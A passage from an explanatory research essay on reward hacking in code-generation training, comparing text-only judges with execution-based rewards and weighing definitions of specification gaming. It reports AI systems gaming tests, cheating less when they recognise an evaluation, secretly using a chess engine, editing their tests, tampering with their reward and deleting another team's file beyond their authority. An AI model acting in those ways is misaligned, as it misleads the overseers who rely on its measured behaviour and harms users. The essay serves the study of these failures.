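| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than gaming executed tests. According to Faisal, the scenarios also include agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or that overstep their authority. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The margins of error are also wide. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place relative to nearby models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

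Other tests give different rates for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a benchmark still under development put Fable 5.2 at about 10% and Opus 5.5 at about 30%, whereas Gray Swan found the same rate for both. The post also describes an environment built to tempt models into cheating, in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%.

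The post calls its results tentative, and they come from a single environment. If they hold more widely, a model that recognises a test could have a low measured rate of cheating but cheat more often in ordinary use. A developer who runs a finished model in a training environment to estimate how exploitable the environment is could get too low an estimate for the same reason.

### What reading and running each miss

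The two kinds of reward fail in largely different ways.

| | Text-only judge | Execution-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The code, sometimes with a reference solution | Errors, output and test results on one machine, sometimes also screenshots or running time |
| Faults it tends to miss | Missing libraries, unplayable files, small errors in plausible code | Wrong results on untested inputs, hardcoded answers, unreadable code |
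| How a policy can earn undeserved reward | Misleading comments, padding, a style the judge favours | Fitting the known tests, interfering with the grading, finding the answer |
| What it needs | A language model to read each program | Tests or another check, the right libraries, a sandbox and time to run |

A developer who runs the code and also has a judge read it can catch faults that either method would miss alone, such as hardcoded answers and unplayable videos. Neither method is likely to catch a program that reads well and passes the tests but breaks on a rare input.

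Running the code doesn't always take the most compute. Li and colleagues used 64 GPUs, half of them to run the judge that looked at the screenshots. Each step took 80 minutes, so the maximum of 40 steps would take about 3,400 GPU-hours. Jing and colleagues, whose reward came from tests and timing, used 597 GPU-hours for the full reward and 553 for pass or fail. The two studies' totals aren't directly comparable because the policies, tasks and hardware differed, but partial credit adds little compute once a system is already running the programs.

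For some goals, such as making a web page look right, nobody can write a complete test. *ReLook* instead runs the page and has a model judge the result. Speed is easier to measure, but *RLPF* needs an expert's version of each program to set the scale. When Jing and colleagues used correct programs by GPT-5.4 instead, the share of correct programs was 50.3%, compared with 54.6% when they used the expert versions.

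A reward for readable code has to come from a judge that reads the code. The developer can still combine it with tests, as in SWE-RM's hybrid reward, so that a working program with clear names scores higher than an untidy working program, but a broken program can't score above either, however clear its names are.

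## Whether accepting code that does not run is specification gaming

A policy that writes the ball script and gets a text-only judge's approval has earned a reward without producing a playable video. This would count as specification gaming under some published definitions but not others. The recorded talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes reward hacking as something people recognise when they see it but find hard to define formally.

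### What the definitions require

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. They blame such results on the misspecified task rather than on the learning algorithm.

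They count the reward function and the training environment as parts of the specification, and say a reward model learned from human feedback can be misspecified too. For example, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that human evaluators thought it was grasping the object. On this broad reading, a judge's approval can be the specification. That matters for the ball script because an empty file doesn't satisfy even the literal wording of the user's request, so the script satisfies only the judge.

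Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe reward hacking in similar terms, as solutions that are "valid in some literal sense" but don't meet the designer's intent. Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. Many later works, including *AI Finds A Way* (2026), treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) calls specification gaming another name for reward hacking, but then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

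The definitions differ first on whether true performance must fall. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the published version of their paper on hackable proxies, requires that optimising the proxy lead to poor true performance. *Correlated Proxies* requires true performance to fall below its level before training. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the SimuScene paper, requires only that the policy exploit the reward without genuinely improving. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a single answer a "hacking sample" if it earns the proxy reward but fails the true one, regardless of the policy's overall performance.

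People also disagree about whether behaviour counts as specification gaming only if the policy learned it from the reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people use the term for two different things. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces a strategy that the developers would have preferred the reward not to favour. Nobody can diagnose this from the finished model alone, because it depends on the reward used in training. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, whatever the origin of the habit. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can produce task gaming without any faulty reward. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) draws a similar line between exploiting rewards in training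 and gaming a task in use.

Bad answers can also get high scores without any learning. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a 2026 experiment in which a model trained against a language-model judge earned inflated scores. Scores were inflated in the same way when the judge's favourite was picked from several answers by a model that had not been trained against it. If gaming has to be learned, only the trained model was gaming, although both procedures favoured the same sort of answer.

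The third disagreement is about whether the policy must know what the designer wants. Amodei and colleagues don't require this. They point out that, to an agent, a bug in the reward is part of how the environment works. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, thinks knowledge should matter when someone accuses a model of cheating. Hoang had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess as a test of "your ability", and the model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When the prompt said "your own reasoning" instead, it used the engine in one of ten. Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking a stated one.

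Brendan Long commented on Hoang's post that an AI that needs such exact wording is dangerous anyway, because users have to find the right wording before they rely on it. That is a good point about risk, but it doesn't show what the model understood. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes that task descriptions never list everything an agent may or may not do, so even careful descriptions leave a grey area.

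A policy's knowledge is also hard to measure. Alex Turner, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, argues that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that even a written remark about getting a higher reward is ambiguous. A definition that depends on the policy's knowledge would therefore be hard to apply to most of the training runs described so far. GRPO also reinforces a habit the judge approves even if the policy knows nothing about the judge.

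### Five cases

The table applies five of these definitions to five cases. "Performance below the start" is the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

| Case | Krakovna and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Performance below the start | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest bug the judge misses | Yes by the wording, no by the examples | No | Doesn't apply to one program | No | No |
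| A policy that improves less than it would under a better reward | No | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Damaged models that still score well | Yes by the wording, no by the examples | No | Only if training caused the damage | No, on present evidence | No |
| A policy that learns a presentation the judge likes | Yes | Yes | Only if performance falls | Yes | Only if it writes for a judge it knows about |
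| A policy that interferes with its tests | Yes | Yes | Only if performance falls | Only if training rewarded it | Yes |

The ball script swaps width and height by mistake. It satisfies the judge without producing a video, so it fits the wording used by Krakovna and colleagues. But in their examples the agent finds a shortcut, and this swap isn't one, because the correct order is no harder to write and would have earned the same approval. Under the definition by Amodei and colleagues, the script shows that the reward can be gamed, but a policy that triggers the flaw once by accident isn't trying to exploit it.

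The rule in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* would classify the script as a hacking sample. The rule suits that paper's experiment because the researchers had planted the loophole and knew what using it looked like. If applied to an ordinary judge, it would count every false acceptance as a hack, even those that are just measurement error.

The animation policy trained with a text-only judge improved less than the one trained with video judges. Most definitions of specification gaming exclude this shortfall because it is a difference between two training runs, not something the policy does. Egashira and colleagues might include it, because they regard training failures caused by systematic errors, especially false acceptances, as a special case of reward hacking. One such failure is a plateau, in which the model improves but stalls too early. The shortfall would not qualify if the judge's errors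 were closer to random and only delayed learning. The published results of the animation experiment can't distinguish a delay from a plateau.

Fetanat's damaged models performed far worse than the base model, but that may not be enough for the judge-trained model to meet the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The cause of the damage is unknown, and the damage probably arose after training. If someone corrupted the files by accident, the damaged model is no longer the policy that training produced. Fetanat states that the findings do not establish reward gaming.

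Su's question-answering model, which learned to add headings and made-up background to its answers, is the clearest case of gaming a judge. The share of answers containing the reference answer fell only slightly. If that share had stayed the same, the same behaviour would not have counted as reward hacking under a definition that requires true performance to fall, so such a definition fits this case poorly. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* would class the case with sycophancy, where training on human approval teaches a model to flatter. The same post uses "task gaming" for cases where a model knows that a language model will grade its text and inserts a sentence asking for a high score.

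Most researchers call it gaming when an agent rewrites its tests, but they classify it in different ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the reward function wrongly gives a high score to bad behaviour, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Turner calls hardcoded test answers an unintended solution and reserves "tampering" for changes to the reward itself. In an experiment meant to lead Anthropic's Claude towards changing its reward, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

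If the user has forbidden any changes to the tests, an agent that changes them violates the literal instruction. Its behaviour satisfies a specification only if the specification is the test result; otherwise the agent is disobeying the user.

For a text-only judge, the most useful condition for specification gaming is that the reward made the behaviour more common. This condition distinguishes the ball script from Su's model, and researchers can check it without guessing at motives by comparing the programs a policy writes at different points in training.

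### From judge errors to gaming, premise by premise

It is tempting to infer gaming directly from a judge's mistakes:

1. The judge approves some programs that fail.
2. Training makes approved programs more common.
3. Therefore, training will produce more programs that fail.

The first premise is true of every judge tested so far. The second is inaccurate for GRPO, which makes a kind of program more common only if the judge approves it more often than the average answer in its group. Even with this correction, the conclusion doesn't follow, because training may favor working programs over failing ones. The argument also needs the premise that, among answers to the same prompt, failing programs are more likely than working ones to be approved or to have some feature that raises approval.

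A judge can approve working programs more often than failing ones overall, but less often within each group of answers to the same task. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the within-group rates matter. Suppose a policy writes equal numbers of programs for an easy task and a hard one. On the easy task, 80% of its programs work, and the judge approves 80% of the working ones and 90% of the failing ones. On the hard task, 20% work, and the judge approves 20% of the working ones and 30% of the failing ones. Over both tasks together, the judge approves 68% of working programs and 42% of failing ones, but on each task its approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for failing programs.

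An approval rate pooled over many tasks can therefore make a judge look safer than it is. In the comparison with human viewers, the text-only judge approved correct animations about three times as often as incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues don't report these rates for each scene, so the judge may still have favoured failing scripts within some scenes.

Fetanat's test with inserted brackets avoids this problem because it compares the same answers with and without the extra bracket. The bracket lowered approval, so the missing premise is false for that judge and that fault. The pooled rates in the replay support the same conclusion. If all of the judge-trained model's answers formed one large group, a valid answer would have an average advantage of +0.33 and an invalid one −0.16.

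*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a training run in which the first premise was true and the conclusion false, although the reward came from weak tests, not a judge. About 48% of the rewarded programs that failed stricter tests contained genuine bugs. But these false acceptances did not become more frequent over 400 steps, or in a continuation that doubled the length of training. The model was already producing the same wrong outputs before training.

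The corrected premise predicts this. A weak test suite gives a reward of 1 to correct programs and to wrong programs that pass it. Both therefore become more common at the same rate relative to rejected programs, and the ratio between them stays the same. The wrong programs would displace the correct ones only if they were easier to write or earned approval more reliably.

Lyu and colleagues found something similar with judges of mathematics answers. On easy problems, where an accepted response gained little, some worthless patterns did not spread even though they started with as many as 9.4 rewarded responses per training step.

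The missing premise can also be true. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rewarded the word "python", and this encouraged a style of answer that led to wrong sums. They also found that a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, although it made more mistakes. A plausible reason is that the right answer is in the middle of a two-sided range but not of a one-sided range.

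### A premise that becomes true during training

Whether the premise holds can change as the policy changes. Take the earlier example of a judge that approves 80% of working programs, 90% of clean-looking broken ones and 30% of other broken ones. Suppose that these rates stay fixed and that each kind of program grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its own approval rate and the current average. If xᵢ is the initial share of kind i, and aᵢ its approval rate, its share after an amount of training t is proportional to

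xᵢ e^(aᵢt)

The table follows the policy from the original mixture.

| Stage | Working | Clean-looking, broken | Other broken | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70% |
| Working share at its peak | 56% | 37% | 7% | 80% |
| Working share back to its initial level | 50% | 49% | 1% | 84% |
| Much later | 21% | 79% | 0% | 88% |

At first, the judge approves failing programs less often overall than working ones, so training helps. The policy mostly replaces obviously broken programs, some with working ones and some with clean-looking broken ones. Once the average approval rate passes 80%, working programs are approved less often than average, and their share starts to fall. The reward rises throughout, so this simple model produces overoptimisation even though the judge never changes.

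Real training may not follow this path, because a policy can learn new kinds of program and the judge's approval rates vary from task to task. But Lyu and colleagues observed the same shift in the average. In four of their runs, the first pattern to spread had a lower approval rate than a second pattern. As the first pattern filled the groups, the average approval approached that pattern's rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate could still gain. In three of the four runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. In the remaining run, the policy had stopped producing the second pattern, so training could not reinforce it.

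### Where the specification is at fault

A judge may accept code that does not run because it was asked the wrong questions, because it cannot observe enough, or because it lacks skill. Fixing one of these faults may do nothing for another.

In the animation experiment, the researchers asked the text-only judge whether the code would execute without errors and save a video. These were the right questions about running the code, but the judge had no run to observe. Wang and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the missing video and the missing run, which are both faults of observation. Amodei and colleagues list "partially observed goals" among the causes of reward hacking, and their cleaning robot with closed eyes is an example.

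The comparison with human viewers supports this diagnosis. The vision-language model agreed with people much more often when it watched the video than when it read the code. Its training was the same both times, so the difference came mainly from the input. The comparison is imperfect because the model may be better at watching videos than at reading Python, and it had two more questions to answer in the text-only version.

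When a judge errs because it can't see the program run, the remedy is to run the program and give the judge the result, or to pass the judge only code that has run successfully. Rewording the question doesn't help, and a more capable judge helps only where the text contains the answer.

The questions in the animation experiment were also incomplete, because neither of the added ones covered whether the video would play. A developer can fix this kind of fault by adding the missing requirement, but here the judge would still have needed the file itself to answer reliably.

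Tests can have the same kind of fault. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of 154 hard programming problems, includes nine that its developers call ambiguous. For some of these, the tests accept only one of several valid outputs, and for at least one problem the accepted output is arbitrary. A genuine solution has almost no chance of passing, while a program with hardcoded answers passes easily. The developers observed much more reward hacking on the ambiguous problems. The remedy is to correct the tests, because making the policy more honest would not help it pass them.

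When the text contains everything the judge needs, the judge probably accepts broken code because it lacks skill. One model in the study by Bayer and colleagues noticed that a write overran its memory by one byte, but excused the error. Running that program once might not have revealed the problem, since a small overrun often has no visible effect. Suitable remedies are a stronger judge, more room to reason, or training on programs with known results. Amodei and colleagues suggest adversarial training, which for code would mean collecting broken programs that fool the judge and training it to reject them. They also suggest combining several rewards, but warn that some bad behaviours may score well on all of them.

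According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a better reward model could in principle solve reward gaming, but whether this works in practice is one of the biggest open questions about reward modeling. Improving a text-only judge could solve the problem only if the judge is also given more than the text.

A better judge or test suite does not help if the agent can replace it, so an agent that edits its tests requires a different fix. *AI Finds A Way* distinguishes a flawed reward, which developers fix by changing what they reward, from an environment with too few constraints, which they fix by closing the gaps. For code, closing the gaps might mean keeping the tests on a separate machine. The paper describes the boundary between the two problems as fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

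### Whether the label matters

Someone who asked for a video and received an empty file has the same problem whether the code had an ordinary bug or the model gamed the judge. A developer might reasonably conclude that the label "specification gaming" is unimportant and that they should run the code and reject whatever fails.

That is good advice for a single program, but a developer in the middle of a training run also has to decide whether to continue, which depends on the cause. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating early in training how much more often the judge approves working programs than failing ones. Gupta and Joshi explain why this difference matters more than the false acceptance rate alone. Comparing answers within a group cancels a false acceptance rate that is the same for all answers, so uniform errors weaken the signal without reversing it. But more training leaves the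 policy unchanged if the difference is zero and makes it worse if the difference is negative.

The cause also determines what to repair. The animation policy was still improving when its training ended, so more steps might have helped even with the same judge. Su's model would probably have kept polishing its presentation until someone changed the judge. For Fetanat's models, changing the reward would not restore a corrupted file. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that if an agent's habit of cheating came from something other than a faulty reward, making the training tasks harder to exploit won't be enough. Developers might instead have to train the model to admit when a task is too difficult.

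A label given early in training may not stay correct. In the calculation above, a developer who checked the policy at its peak would have found more working programs than at the start and no sign of gaming by the *Correlated Proxies* definition. Further training with the same judge would have undone the gain. Developers sometimes limit such damage with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues found that this penalty can prevent an extreme collapse but can't make a misleading judge useful.
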